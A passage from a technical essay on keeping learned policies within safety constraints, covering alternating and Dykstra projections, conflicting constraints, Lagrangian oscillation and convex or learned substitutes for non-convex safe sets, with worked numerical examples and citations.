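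Researchers showed in 2026 that merging two models that each pass safety checks can produce an unsafe one, so the set of weights that pass those checks is not convex. The set of weights that produce a given behavior is not convex either, as in the example of the network with swapped hidden units, because models can behave identically but store their abilities in different places.

It is therefore unknown how far from an aligned model the safe region can still be treated as approximately convex. Random perturbations suggest that the region is wide in most directions, but harmful fine-tuning can move a model out of it within ten training steps. Much less is known about separately trained models, whose safe regions may not be connected. A more direct test of convexity would be to fine-tune many safe models from the same parent, average them in pairs, and attack the averages as hard as the models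 that went into them. Until someone does this at several distances, the safest weight projection is to move a model a short way back towards a parent already known to be safe, then test its safety again.

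## Meeting several constraints by repeated projection

A robot usually has to respect several limits at once, for example on red fruit, collisions and battery use. If each limit defines a half-space, the safety set is the intersection of the half-spaces, which is convex. A simple formula gives the nearest point in a single half-space, but generally not in an intersection, because correcting one violation can cause another. Repeated projection corrects for one constraint at a time and cycles through them until the violations disappear.

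### Alternating projections and their speed

The method of alternating projections moves a point to the nearest member of one set, moves the result to the nearest member of a second set, and repeats. With three or more sets, it is usually called cyclic projection. In finite dimensions, which covers network weights, the iterates converge to a point in all the sets if the sets are closed and convex and share at least one point. Because projection onto a convex set is nonexpansive, no step moves the iterates farther from any point that lies in all the sets.

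How long this takes depends on the angle at which the sets cross. If two straight lines cross at an angle t, a point on the first line at distance r from the crossing projects to a point on the second at distance r cos t, which projects back to a point on the first at distance r cos² t. Each full cycle therefore multiplies the error by cos² t. *The rate of linear convergence of the Douglas-Rachford algorithm for subspaces* (2013) gives this as the best possible rate for flat sets in general.

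| Angle | Error left after one cycle | Cycles for a thousandfold reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 60° | 25% | 5 |
| 10° | 97% | 226 |
| 1° | 99.97% | about 22,700 |

Alternating projection converges even more slowly when the sets only touch. For example, a disc of radius 1 centred on (0, 1) touches the x-axis only at (0, 0). Starting from (1, 0), the distance to that point after n cycles is 1/√(n + 1), so reducing it by a factor of 1,000 takes 999,999 cycles.

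*About intrinsic transversality of pairs of sets* (Kruger, 2017) shows that, for two convex sets, the error shrinks geometrically if and only if the sets are linearly regular, meaning that a point's distance from the intersection is at most a fixed multiple of its distance from the farther set. The disc and the axis fail this test. The point (0.01, 0) lies on the axis and is only 0.00005 from the disc but 0.01 from the intersection, and the ratio of the second distance to the first grows as the point approaches the intersection.

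For two cost limits, the gradients determine the angle. With both gradients scaled to length 1, c is the cosine of the angle between them. If c is zero or positive, reducing one cost doesn't raise the other, so a single pass satisfies both linearised limits. If c is negative, removing a violation v of one limit can create a violation of |c|v in the other, and c²v is left after a full cycle. The 10° row of the table corresponds to c = −0.985.

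*Gradient Shaping for Multi-Constraint Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses the same cosine to classify pairs of constraints. Two constraints are "redundant" if the cosine is above a chosen positive threshold and "conflicting" if it is below a chosen negative one. In the paper's driving example, staying in lane is redundant with avoiding a collision but conflicts with keeping up a minimum speed. The classification depends on the current policy, so a pair of constraints that is easy to satisfy early in training can become slow to satisfy later.

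A small angle also magnifies errors in the constraints. If an estimation error shifts one of two crossing lines by ε, the crossing moves by ε/sin t along the other line, which is about 5.8ε at 10°. *Characterization of Regularity via Variational Stability of Alternating Projection Sequences* (Battistoni, Daniilidis and colleagues, 2025) proves that when errors shrink to zero as the algorithm runs, alternation still reaches the right set exactly when the pair is regular, provided the sets of closest points are bounded. Regularity means that a point very near both sets must be near their intersection. In finite dimensions every such pair is regular, so vanishing errors are harmless. But a training run with a fixed batch size has errors that don't vanish, and a small angle magnifies them.

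### Dykstra's correction

Alternating projection finds a safe point, but it may not be the nearest one. With a starting point of (2, 1) and the constraints y ≤ 0 and x + y ≤ 0, projecting onto the first constraint gives (2, 0), and projecting that point onto the second gives (1, −1). This satisfies both constraints, so the method stops, but the nearest safe point is (0.5, −0.5). Projecting onto x + y ≤ 0 first would have found it in one step.

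Alternating projection never moves farther from the nearest safe point, so its answer is at most twice as far from the start as that point is. In this example, the answer is 2.24 from the start and the nearest safe point is 2.12 away.

Dykstra's algorithm finds the nearest point by storing a correction for each set. Before it projects onto a set again, it adds back the movement that the set's previous projection caused. Vestini and Kempf (2025), in *Fast-Forwarding Stalling in Dykstra's Algorithm*, write the step for set i as

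new x = projection of (x + eᵢ) onto set i

new eᵢ = eᵢ + old x − new x

with every eᵢ starting at zero. On the same example:

| Cycle and constraint | Correction added | Point after projection | New correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, y ≤ 0 | (0, 0) | (2, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1, x + y ≤ 0 | (0, 0) | (1, −1) | (1, 1) |
| 2, y ≤ 0 | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 2, x + y ≤ 0 | (1, 1) | (0.5, −0.5) | (1.5, 1.5) |

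In the second cycle the algorithm undoes the first move, because the constraint x + y ≤ 0 makes that move unnecessary. The Boyle–Dykstra theorem guarantees that, for closed convex sets with a common point, the algorithm converges to the common point nearest the starting point.

For half-spaces, each stored correction is a multiple of the constraint's gradient, so it is enough to store one non-negative number per constraint, called its multiplier. Each step sets one multiplier to its best value while holding the others fixed, a method known as coordinate descent. Tibshirani (2017), in *Dykstra's Algorithm, ADMM, and Coordinate Descent*, proves an exact equivalence of this kind for a broad class of regression problems.

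The same problem arises with KL divergence. For example, the robot at the fruit patch, whose moves have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, might have to meet two limits: an expected cost of at most 0.5 and a probability of driving through of at most 0.1.

| Method | Turn away | Skirt | Drive through | KL divergence from original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternation, probability limit first | 0.588 | 0.324 | 0.088 | 0.048 |
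| Alternation, cost limit first | 0.635 | 0.265 | 0.100 | 0.049 |
| Nearest policy that meets both limits | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.040 |

Alternation stops after one pass whichever set comes first, and neither order gives the nearest policy. *Iterative Bregman Projections for Regularized Transportation Problems* (2014) gives the KL form of Dykstra's algorithm, whose correction multiplies each probability by a stored ratio instead of adding a stored difference. The theorem in *Probabilistic classification from possibilistic data* (2026) guarantees convergence to the KL projection if the sets are closed and convex and share a point whose entries are all positive. *Regularized Optimal Transport and the Rot Mover's Distance* (2016) points out that constraints that are linear equations, such as the requirement that probabilities add up to 1, don't need the correction, but cost limits do because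 they are inequalities.

### Stalling

Dykstra's algorithm can stall for an arbitrarily long time before it starts moving again, as Bauschke, Burachik and colleagues (2020) show in *On Dykstra's algorithm*. Vestini and Kempf reproduce a case that starts at (−4, 1.4) and uses two sets, the square with corners at (±1, ±1) and the line through (0, 1) and (2, 0). The nearest point in both sets is (0, 1), but up to cycle 16 the algorithm visits the same two points in every cycle, (−1, 1) in the square and (−0.8, 1.4) on the line. Only the stored correction changes, by 0.2 per cycle in the horizontal direction. If the start were (−40, 1.4), the stall would last until cycle 196.

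A program that stops when the point stops changing would return one of these two points, each of which violates a constraint. The stopping rule should therefore check the constraints. For half-spaces, Vestini and Kempf derive the exact length of a stall as soon as it begins, and their version of the algorithm skips to its end. In the example, it detects the stall at cycle 2 and jumps 14 cycles ahead. Even so, nobody can calculate in advance how many cycles a given accuracy will take, because the known bound depends on when the algorithm identifies which constraints matter. Stopping after a fixed number of cycles can return an unsafe point, or one no closer to the answer than the starting point.

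### What PCPO would need

Yang and colleagues propose, in two sentences, that PCPO could handle several constraints by alternating projections. Each constraint would need its own cost estimate, gradient aᵢ and violation bᵢ, and the KL version would also need a separate approximation of H⁻¹aᵢ. The projections would then take little compute, because each one moves the weights along one of the vectors L⁻¹aᵢ, so the program only has to track one number per constraint, however large the network is.

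Alternation would keep one of PCPO's good properties. If the current policy satisfies every linearised limit, no projection moves the new policy farther from the current one, so with the KL distance the update stays inside the approximate trust region. But alternation can lose reward. Suppose that distance is Euclidean, the reward is x + 2y, each reward step is (1, 2), and the limits are again y ≤ 0 and x + y ≤ 0. The best safe policy is (0, 0), since the reward is the sum of y and x + y, and neither may be positive. From (1, −1), the reward step leads to (2, 1) and alternation leads back to (1, −1), so training is stuck there with a reward of −1. If training starts at the best policy, (0, 0), the first update moves it to (0.5, −0.5), and later ones approach (1, −1).

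With the exact projection, the policy moves from (1, −1) to (0.5, −0.5) and then to (0, 0), where it stays. The loss from alternation shrinks in proportion to the reward step, so it may be small in practice, but there is little reason to accept it because Dykstra's algorithm requires almost no extra computation here. With only a few limits, an ordinary quadratic-programming solver can also find the multipliers directly.

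### Constraints that cannot all hold

Two linearised cost limits with nonzero gradients can always be satisfied together unless the gradients are parallel, so an outright conflict is unlikely in a network with many weights. But when the gradients point in nearly opposite directions, satisfying both limits can require a very long step. If a policy violates both limits by the same distance v in weight space and the gradients are 170° apart, the nearest point that satisfies both is about 11.5v away. The tangent approximations can be badly wrong at that distance. A trust region can also exclude every point that satisfies both limits, leaving no solution, as with CPO's infeasible updates.

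When two closed convex sets have no common point, alternating projections converge to a closest pair of points, one in each set, if such a pair exists. Censor and Zaknoon (2018), in *Algorithms and Convergence Results of Projection Methods for Inconsistent Feasibility Problems*, trace this result to Cheney and Goldstein in 1959. A closest pair always exists when each set is defined by finitely many half-spaces, but may not exist for curved sets. For example, the region above the curve y = 1/x for x > 0 gets arbitrarily close to the half-space y ≤ 0 without reaching it, so the iterates diverge to infinity.

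The closest pair exists for the robot in the corridor with a person approaching from each side. Alternating projection switches forever between moving right and moving left, both at 0.5 metres per second. If the program stops after a fixed number of cycles, the robot drives away from the person protected by the last rule applied and towards the other.

With three sets, the iterates can go round a triangle. Suppose three people, A, B and C, approach the robot from directions 120° apart, and each rule requires it to retreat from one of them at 0.5 metres per second or more. The robot can't satisfy all three rules, because its speeds away from the three people always add up to zero. If the program applies the rules in the order A, B, C, the velocity at the end of each cycle converges to one at which the robot retreats from C at 0.5 metres per second, moves neither towards nor away from B, and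 drives towards A at 0.5 metres per second. In the order C, B, A, the robot ends up driving towards C. The order of the rules therefore determines who is in danger, and the last rule gets the highest priority.

For two sets, such a cycle is a closest pair of points, so it is the best compromise as measured by distance. Baillon, Combettes and Cominetti (2011), in *There is no variational characterization of the cycles*, prove that for three or more sets, in two or more dimensions, no single function has the cycles as its minimisers for every choice of convex sets. The question had been open since the 1960s.

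The proof for three sets is short. Suppose such a function Φ(y₁, y₂, y₃) exists, where y₃ is the projection of y₁ onto the third set, y₂ the projection of y₃ onto the second, and y₁ the projection of y₂ onto the first. Let the first set contain only the origin and the second only a point z at distance 1 from it. Then y₃ must be the point of the third set nearest the origin, whatever that set is. This forces Φ(0, z, y₃) to depend only on the length of y₃, except at countably many lengths. Now let the second set be the segment from −z to z and the third a single point ρz, with ρ above 1. The cycle then has y₂ = z, so

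Φ(0, z, ρz) < Φ(0, −z, ρz)

Replacing ρz by −ρz gives Φ(0, −z, −ρz) < Φ(0, z, −ρz). For almost every ρ, changing the sign of the third argument makes no difference, so these two inequalities contradict each other.

The theorem means that a designer can't rely on cyclic projection to resolve conflicts between rules by any fixed principle, although a particular cycle may still have a sensible interpretation. The designer should therefore choose the principle explicitly. Baillon and colleagues describe a simple alternative that projects the current point onto every set separately and averages the results. If at least one set is bounded, this minimises the sum of squared distances to the sets, and the order of the rules no longer matters. In the example with three people, the robot stands still with this method and every rule falls short by 0.5, whereas in the cycle one rule holds, one falls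 short by 0.5 and one by 1.

A compromise that violates every constraint slightly may be worse than one that satisfies the most important constraint. Censor and Zaknoon describe a method by Combettes and Bondon that satisfies the hard constraints exactly and minimises the total violation of the soft ones. For a robot, avoiding collisions could be a hard constraint and keeping a comfortable distance from people a soft one. The hard constraints must still have a common point, and the method needs a way to project onto their intersection.

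Shortening the steps also helps. If each step covers only a fraction of the distance to the set, and the fractions shrink towards zero slowly enough, the total squared violation converges to its minimum whether or not the constraints conflict, as long as the iterates stay bounded. De Pierro conjectured in 2001 that if the fraction is instead fixed within each run, the cycles approach the least-squares solution nearest the start as the fraction is made smaller from one run to the next. Cominetti, Roshchina and Williamson disproved this in 2018 with a counterexample using three bounded convex sets in three dimensions.

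### Non-convex sets can trap the method

Alternation can also fail when a common point exists, if one of the sets is not convex. Let one set be the x-axis and the other the two points (0, 0) and (3, 1), so that their only common point is (0, 0). From (3, 0), the nearest of the two points is (3, 1), and the nearest point of the axis to (3, 1) is (3, 0), so the method moves between (3, 0) and (3, 1) forever. Every start on the axis with x above 5/3 ends in this cycle, while starts with x below 5/3 reach (0, 0) in one step.

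This pair is linearly regular, which would guarantee fast convergence if both sets were convex. Instead, the gap between successive points settles at a positive value, here 1, as it would for two convex sets that don't meet. An engineer therefore couldn't tell from the iterates alone whether the constraints conflict or the method started in the wrong place.

Theorems for non-convex sets are therefore local. Lewis, Luke and Malick (2018), in *Local convergence for alternating and averaged nonconvex projections*, assume that the two sets cross properly at a common point and that one of them is "super-regular" there, meaning roughly that it looks nearly convex at small scales. Alternating projections that start close enough to that point then converge geometrically to a common point. For the averaged method, they assume only the proper crossing, even with several sets of arbitrary shape.

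Drusvyatskiy, Ioffe and Lewis (2016), in *Transversality and alternating projections for nonconvex sets*, drop the super-regularity assumption for alternation as well. Their condition is transversality. For two sets X and Y with a common point z it says

N_X(z) ∩ −N_Y(z) = {0}

where N_X(z) contains the directions that point perpendicularly out of X at z. For two smooth safety limits, this means that their outward directions at z are not exactly opposite. If θ is the smallest angle between a direction in N_Y(z) and one in −N_X(z), each cycle near z multiplies the gap by a factor that can be arbitrarily close to cos²(θ/2). The guarantee is cautious. For two lines at 10° it promises a thousandfold reduction in about 906 cycles, though 226 are enough.

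In the example with two points, alternation converges from any start near (0, 0), which is consistent with the local theory. The start at x = 3 is too far away for that theory to apply.

### Checking the conditions for a neural policy

Exact transversality is probably the smallest concern, because Drusvyatskiy and colleagues prove that, for sets defined by polynomial inequalities, shifting one of them by almost any amount makes every crossing transversal. However, a crossing at 0.1° is also transversal, and at that angle reducing the error a thousandfold takes over two million cycles. The size of the angle therefore matters, but an engineer can measure it only at policies the algorithm has visited, while the theorem uses the angle at a common point that nobody has found yet. *Optimal Convergence Rates for Generalized Alternating Projections* (2017) shows that, for flat sets, a natural estimate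 of the angle from the iterates is always too large, so it predicts convergence that is too fast.

The optimism about transversality does not extend to absolute prohibitions, for which the operator wants the strictest guarantee. When the cost is smooth and non-negative and its limit is zero, the cost gradient vanishes on the safety set, so conditions based on the gradients fail there.

The theorems also assume a projection onto the true set, which is unrealistic for a non-convex set of network weights. Drusvyatskiy and Lewis (2018), in *Inexact alternating projections on nonconvex sets*, prove that projecting onto the linearised constraints, as PCPO does, is accurate enough. Near a common point where the gradients of the active constraints are linearly independent, the error of the linearised projection is at most proportional to the squared distance from the set. Alternating between this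 projection and an exact projection onto a second, well-behaved set then still converges geometrically.

That result requires linearising all the constraints at once and solving one quadratic program, rather than alternating between them. It also assumes exact gradients and twice continuously differentiable constraint functions, while PCPO estimates its gradients from samples. Most importantly, none of these theorems gives a numerical bound on how close the start has to be. PCPO's small steps make a close start plausible when the current policy is already safe. For a randomly initialised policy that violates several limits, I know of no test that would show the start is close enough.

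### Several constraints in reinforcement learning

In *Trust Region-Based Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Constraints* (2023), Kim, Lee and Oh tested handling all the linearised limits together. Their algorithm, SDAC, updates the policy normally if some policy in the trust region satisfies every limit. If none does, SDAC solves a quadratic program for the smallest change, in approximate KL distance, that satisfies all the linearised limits. It caps each violation so that a limit with a large gradient can't dominate, and it shortens any step that would leave the trust region.

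On simulated locomotion tasks with several constraints, SDAC needed 1.93 times fewer steps than the second-best method to satisfy all of them. SDAC also estimates costs differently from its competitors, so the projection may not explain all of the improvement. Kim and colleagues prove that their recovery step reaches a safe policy in finite time, but the proof assumes that the constraints are convex functions of the weights, which is generally false for neural networks.

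Yao and colleagues instead use fewer constraints per update. Their method, GradS, goes through the constraints in random order and drops any whose gradient is too similar or too opposed to one it has already kept. It then picks one of the remaining gradients at random. They argue that redundant constraints make a policy overcautious and conflicting ones trap it in a poor local optimum, and they report better safety and reward on modified benchmark tasks. But their convergence bound has an error term that grows with the number of dropped constraints, so the guarantee is weakest when conflicts are common. Hao and colleagues raise a related objection to an earlier method, PCRPO. It guarantees improvement only in the sum of its objectives, so one objective can get worse while the sum improves.

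*Reinforcement Learning with Convex Constraints* (2019) projects a list of each policy's expected costs, rather than its weights, onto a convex set of acceptable values. If the constraints are separate upper limits, the projection lowers every excessive entry to its limit, so there is no need to alternate between projections. The algorithm repeatedly trains policies against the remaining violation and returns a random mixture of them, which approximately minimises the distance to the acceptable set. This guarantee, like others for mixtures, doesn't cover the individual policies.

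### Oscillation in Lagrangian training

The main alternative to projection adjusts a multiplier for each constraint during training, and it has a different problem with repetition. Take the canister robot again, with a reward of 1 and one unit of harm for opening the canister, and a limit of 0.2 on the expected harm h. In a simplified model, training raises h at a rate equal to its net benefit, and the multiplier λ rises at a rate equal to the violation:

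dh/dt = 1 − λ

dλ/dt = h − 0.2

The balance point is h = 0.2 and λ = 1. If training starts from h = 0 and λ = 1, however, the harm swings between 0 and 0.4 indefinitely. It averages 0.2, but the policy is unsafe half of the time. The multiplier adds up past violations, so it is highest just as the policy becomes safe again, and it keeps pushing the harm down. In this model, the swings grow when training updates h and λ together in discrete steps.

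Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, recognised this as what control engineers call integral control. They add a term proportional to the current violation and another based on how fast the cost is changing. In the model, adding the current violation to λ with a weight of 1 lowers the peak harm from 0.4 to about 0.26, and the swings then die out. Their method set a new state of the art on Safety Gym, a set of simulated control tasks.

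Dykstra's algorithm also adjusts multipliers, but only within a single update, while the linearised constraints stay fixed. The multipliers start again from zero at the next update, so a projection method doesn't carry outdated ones from one policy to the next. It can still overshoot if the linearisation is poor or the cost estimate is noisy.

Damping the multiplier can reduce reward. In an experiment from *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023), a standard method oscillated so much that its final policy violated the constraint. The PID method hardly oscillated but ended far from the best reward. An "optimistic" method, which uses the latest gradient to predict the next one, avoided the oscillation and came close to the best safe policy.

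*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) uses optimistic steps to train a language model to be helpful within safety limits, because developers deploy the final model.

Oscillation remains a research problem. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) estimates disturbances to the cost and compensates for them, and shows that the ordinary and PID updates are, in form, special cases of its own. Its tests are all in simulation. Oscillation gets worse when every state has its own constraint, because a network then has to output a different multiplier for each one. According to *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), such a network can spread a high multiplier from a hazard to safe states nearby, which penalises harmless behaviour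 and aggravates the oscillation. The paper adds a quadratic penalty on violations to stabilise training.

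## Replacing a non-convex set with one that can be projected onto

When the true safety set is not convex, engineers usually project onto a substitute. The substitute can be one convex set inside the true one, several convex sets that together cover most of it, a small safe region that the algorithm rebuilds around the current policy at every step, or the image of a ball under a learned map. All four can keep the result safe in theory, but they differ in which safe policies they can reach and how far they move a proposed policy.

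### One convex piece

A convex inner approximation contains only safe points, but it leaves out part of a non-convex safe region. For example, a robot, treated as a point, might move in a square room with sides of 2 metres and a round post of radius 0.5 metres in the middle. The free floor has an area of 4 − π/4, or about 3.21 square metres. A convex set that avoids the post must lie on one side of a straight line that touches the post. The largest such set is the strip between a wall and a line parallel to it, which is 0.5 metres wide and 2 metres long. It covers 31% of the free floor.

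How much this replacement harms performance depends on where the policy sends the robot. If the engineer keeps the strip along the east wall, a robot that works there is unaffected. But with the post at the origin, a robot sent to the safe position (−0.75, 0) ends up at (0.5, 0), 1.25 metres away.

### Several convex pieces

Four overlapping strips, one along each wall, cover everything except a square of side 1 around the post, or 93% of the free floor. Eight pieces, each bounded by one of eight evenly spaced tangents to the post, would cover 98.7%. To project onto such a union, the software projects onto each piece and keeps the result nearest the original point.

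The choice between pieces is discrete, so it adds jumps. Exact projection out of the round post jumps only at the centre, but projection out of the square hole jumps along both diagonals. For example, the proposals (0.21, 0.20) and (0.20, 0.21) are 1.4 centimetres apart. Projecting onto the strips moves them to (0.5, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.5), which are 42 centimetres apart, while exact projection would leave them 2.4 centimetres apart.

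The number of combinations can also grow exponentially. If a planner chooses ten future positions and a speed limit links them, it has to choose among the four strips for all ten positions together, which gives 4¹⁰ combinations, or over a million.

In *ShardNet*, Chung and Kousik (2026) train a network to estimate the distance from a proposed action to each piece of the union, and the software projects onto the piece with the smallest estimate. A separate check excludes empty pieces, so the result is always in the union. A bad estimate only makes the correction larger than necessary.

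Chung and Kousik tested this on a double integrator, a system with a position and a speed whose action is an acceleration. With a safe set of two pieces, the controller imitated a target policy with an error of 0.3, compared with 0.8 for an earlier method that trains a controller first and then repairs its violations. In a harder test, a small network defined the safe set, which split into between 5,325 and 13,251 pieces. When they had formally verified the learned set, none of the 3,000 simulated runs violated it. On an unverified set, 0.67% of runs broke the safety constraint, and in another check 0.17% reached a state with no allowed action. Projection can make such errors worse, because it moves unsafe proposals to the boundary of the learned set, where the set is most likely to be wrong.

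Even this simple system required thousands of pieces, so larger systems could require far more. The network that defined the set had 64 hidden units, which can divide a three-dimensional space into at most 43,745 regions. In ten dimensions, the same number of units could produce up to about 184 billion.

Risk limits are a more favourable case. As shown earlier, a limit on the average cost of the worst runs is not convex in occupancy, even if the state records the cost so far. But the average over the worst share α of runs equals the smallest value, over all thresholds t, of

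t + E[max(0, C − t)]/α

where C is the total cost of a run. For a fixed t this expression is linear in occupancy, and it is never below the true tail average. Capping it at the limit therefore gives a half-space that contains only safe policies, and the half-spaces for all values of t together make up the whole safety set.

In the earlier example, with α = 0.5 and a limit of 4, the policy with a sure cost of 4 satisfies the cap at t = 4, and the policy with a 25% chance of costing 8 satisfies it at t = 0. Their mixture can break the limit because they are in different pieces. An engineer can solve the convex problem for a range of thresholds and keep the best answer, which replaces the discrete choice with a search over one number. Variance works the same way, with E[(C − m)²] in place of the expression above and a search over m.

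### The convex hull of safe demonstrations

An engineer without a formula for the constraint may still have examples of safe behaviour. Lindner and colleagues take the convex hull of the demonstrations, the set of all weighted averages of the demonstrators' expected feature totals. If costs are linear in the features, as their theorem assumes, every policy whose totals lie in the hull is safe, because its costs are weighted averages of the demonstrators' costs.

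Suppose the features are the numbers of green apples and red fruit collected per run, and the true limit, which the method doesn't know, is five red fruit. Three safe demonstrators average (0, 0), (10, 1) and (20, 3). A policy that averages 25 green apples and 4 red fruit is safe but lies outside their hull. The method has to exclude it because the demonstrations are equally consistent with a limit of 20 green apples. The same reasoning applies to any point outside a hull, because some flat boundary separates the point from the hull, and that boundary could be the real limit. Lindner and colleagues therefore prove that the hull is the largest set anyone can guarantee is safe without further assumptions.

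If the reward is also a weighted sum of the features, the best point of the hull is always one of its corners, and each corner is a demonstrator. In an unchanged environment, the method can therefore do no better than copy the best demonstrator. Lindner and colleagues included that as a baseline, and it scored the same as their method on 10 × 10 gridworlds. The hull helped when the environment changed. They took demonstrations from a world where moves sometimes went wrong and tested both methods in one where moves always worked, and only the copied policies became unsafe.

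In a driving simulation, the method needed about 200 demonstrations to earn high rewards. When the hull was small, the optimiser sometimes failed to find any policy in it, and the program fell back on a controller that kept the car stopped before the intersection and earned no reward.

The number of demonstrations required by the theory grows rapidly with the number of features. A safety set with n limits and d features can have on the order of n^(d/2) corners, and each useful corner needs a demonstrator. For a set with 100,000 corners, roughly the number for ten limits and ten features, the theorem guarantees the best safe reward with 95% confidence after about 29 million optimal demonstrations. This is an upper bound, and far fewer may be enough. The expected features also have to be estimated from runs, and halving the tolerated violation requires four times as many runs per demonstrator.

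The convex hull of a hundred demonstrators has at most 99 dimensions. In a space with thousands of features, that hull has no volume, so almost every new policy falls outside it. Computing an exact hull in such a space is also intractable, so Chen and colleagues trained a classifier for the Safety Polytope instead.

Finally, the demonstrations have to be safe. If someone adds a demonstrator who averages (30, 9), the hull will contain (25, 6), which breaks the limit of five.

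### A local region rebuilt at every step

PCPO's tangent half-space can contain unsafe policies. Cao, Borrelli and Joa (2025), in *Constrained Policy Optimization via Sampling-Based Weight-Space Projection*, replace it with a curved region that doesn't, provided they know how sharply the constraint can bend. They call the method SCPO. Let g(θ) be a safety measurement for weights θ that is positive when the policy is unsafe. If the gradient of g changes by at most ℓ per unit of distance, then an update Δ satisfies

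g(θ + Δ) ≤ g(θ) + ∇g(θ)·Δ + (ℓ/2)|Δ|²

SCPO requires the right-hand side to be at most zero. With one constraint, the allowed updates form a ball, and with several they form an intersection of balls, which is convex.

The canister problem, with the constraint pq ≤ 0.2 and ℓ = 1, shows how this method differs from using a tangent. From the policy (0.3, 0.3), the allowed region is the ball p² + q² ≤ 0.4. Every policy in the ball is safe because 2pq is never more than p² + q². If both probabilities rise equally, they can reach 0.447, which is on the true boundary. The tangent from the same point allowed 0.483, where the expected harm is 0.234, above the limit of 0.2. But the ball excludes many safe policies, such as (1, 0), until later steps bring the policy closer to them.

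SCPO doesn't compute ∇g, because it assumes that engineers can measure safety in simulated runs but can't differentiate it. It stores recent updates and the safety measured after each one, and is limited to combinations of those updates. It estimates the slopes from the stored measurements and adds an allowance for the error. The projection then has one unknown per stored update, however many weights the network has.

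The safety argument is by induction, starting from a safe initial policy. A zero update is always allowed, so the projection always has a solution, and that solution gives another safe policy for the next step to start from. To obtain a safe initial policy, Cao and colleagues take a certified backup controller and add a neural network that initially outputs zero.

Two small experiments tested SCPO. In one, a network learned the curve sin x + sin 3x + sin 7x but had to keep its output between −1.4 and 1.4, a range the curve exceeds. SCPO followed the curve where it was safe and flattened out at the limit, with no violations at the 64 points checked. Training with a penalty of weight 1 violated the limit, even though that method could use the constraint's gradient.

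The other experiment used a double integrator with position and speed limits of ±15 and acceleration limits of ±1. The network had to imitate a deliberately aggressive and erratic "expert". By the sixteenth round of training, the policy behaved more like the expert but could still bring the system to rest from the same region as the backup controller could. The expert failed over a substantial part of that region.

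Cao and colleagues acknowledge that ℓ is difficult to compute for a neural policy. They start from the largest slope seen among the sampled updates and raise ℓ when the bound fails. If ℓ is too low, the region can include unsafe points. With ℓ = 0.5 in the canister problem, for example, it would include (0.462, 0.462), where the harm is 0.213. SCPO would catch this particular error because it measures each candidate's safety before accepting it and retries with a larger ℓ if the candidate fails.

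That check keeps the policy safe in the scenarios the engineer tests, so a poor ℓ mostly means more attempts. In other scenarios, safety depends on the tested ones being representative. Cao and colleagues use a hand-picked set of safety-critical scenarios and leave the method of choosing them to future work. In the curve experiment, neighbouring test points were about 0.1 apart, so the network could in principle have exceeded the limit between them.

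SCPO is also conservative. It only recombines updates it has already tried, so if they all lead towards danger, it can shrink them but can't find a way around it.

### Constraint layers and learned maps

Another approach makes the correction part of the network, so that every output is safe. This works very well for convex sets. *SOC-Net* (2026) handles second-order cone constraints, which cap the length of a vector at the value of a linear expression. One example is a speed limit proportional to the distance from a wall. The network's output satisfies the constraint for all inputs and weights. If the software stops the calculation early, the result is less accurate but still safe.

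*HardNet++* (Goertzen, Alim and colleagues, 2026) handles curved non-convex constraints by repeatedly linearising them and correcting the output. Under certain regularity conditions, this satisfies the constraints to any chosen tolerance. However, the corrected outputs can all still be slightly unsafe, like the canister policies that approached a harm of 0.2 from above. Aiming for a slightly stricter limit fixes this if the tolerance is known.

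If a non-convex set is star-convex, pulling proposals towards its centre can avoid the jumps that nearest-point projection makes. A set is star-convex if it contains a point, its centre, from which the straight line to any other point of the set stays inside the set. The set √|x| + √|y| ≤ 1 from the discussion of safety basins is star-convex but not convex. The point (1, 1) has two nearest points in this set, (1, 0) and (0, 1), so a small change in a proposal near (1, 1) can make its projection jump from one to the other. Pulling (1, 1) straight towards the origin, which is the set's centre, gives (0.25, 0.25) instead. This correction is slightly longer, 1.06 instead of 1, but it changes continuously with the proposal.

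*HoP* (2025) builds this idea into a network that outputs a direction from an interior point and a fraction of the distance to the boundary. *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning* (2026) uses a similar map to send every output into the interior of a convex set. The map avoids the zero derivatives that projection causes during training, though the derivative along the ray still shrinks for outputs far outside the set.

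*Homeomorphic Projection to Ensure Neural-Network Solution Feasibility for Constrained Optimization* (Liang, Chen and Low, 2024) learns the map for more general shapes by training an invertible network to deform a ball into the safety set. To correct an unsafe proposal, the method finds the matching point in the ball's space and moves it towards the centre, testing the real constraint along the way, until the result is safe. Safety only requires that the ball's centre maps to a safe point. The quality of the rest of the map determines how far the correction moves the proposal. If the map is exact, the correction is at most D times as long as the shortest one, where D is the ratio between the map's greatest and least stretching.

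The method was tested on the non-convex problem of setting generators in a power grid. On a grid with 118 nodes and 344 variables, a neural network's proposals met the limits in 95% of cases, and the correction raised this to 100%. In the corrected cases, the method was about 23 times as fast as solving the problem again, while ordinary projection was 1.7 times as fast. But the correction raised the error in the running cost from 0.6% to 2.4%, while ordinary projection left it at 0.6%. The speed comparison somewhat favours the learned method, since it ran on a graphics processor and the solvers did not.

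The method assumes that the safety set is a deformed ball. All bounded closed convex sets with an interior qualify, and so do star-convex ones under mild conditions, but a ring doesn't. Liang and colleagues warn that on a ring the map either becomes infinitely distorted or covers only part of the set. The room with a post in the middle is a ring. A map could cover all of the room except a thin slit from the post to a wall, but positions on opposite sides of the slit would then be close together in the room and far apart in the ball.

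*Efficient Bisection Projection to Ensure Neural-Network Solution Feasibility for Optimization* (Liang and Chen, 2025) does not use the ball. Its network predicts a point inside the safety set, and the software searches along the straight line from that point to the proposal. As *DiffSlack* (2026) notes, this method covers general bounded closed sets, including rings, as long as they have an interior. However, the correction can be much longer than necessary. If the predicted point in the room is (0.75, 0) and the proposal is (−0.4, 0), the search stops at (0.5, 0), 0.9 metres from the proposal. The nearest safe position, (−0.5, 0), is 0.1 metres from the proposal.

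### Why expansion needs a connected safety set

SCPO's allowed region is convex and contains the current policy. If the smoothness bound holds, every policy on the straight line from the current policy to the next is therefore safe, so training stays in the connected part of the safety set where it started. A method with a formula for the whole safety set can jump between its disconnected parts.

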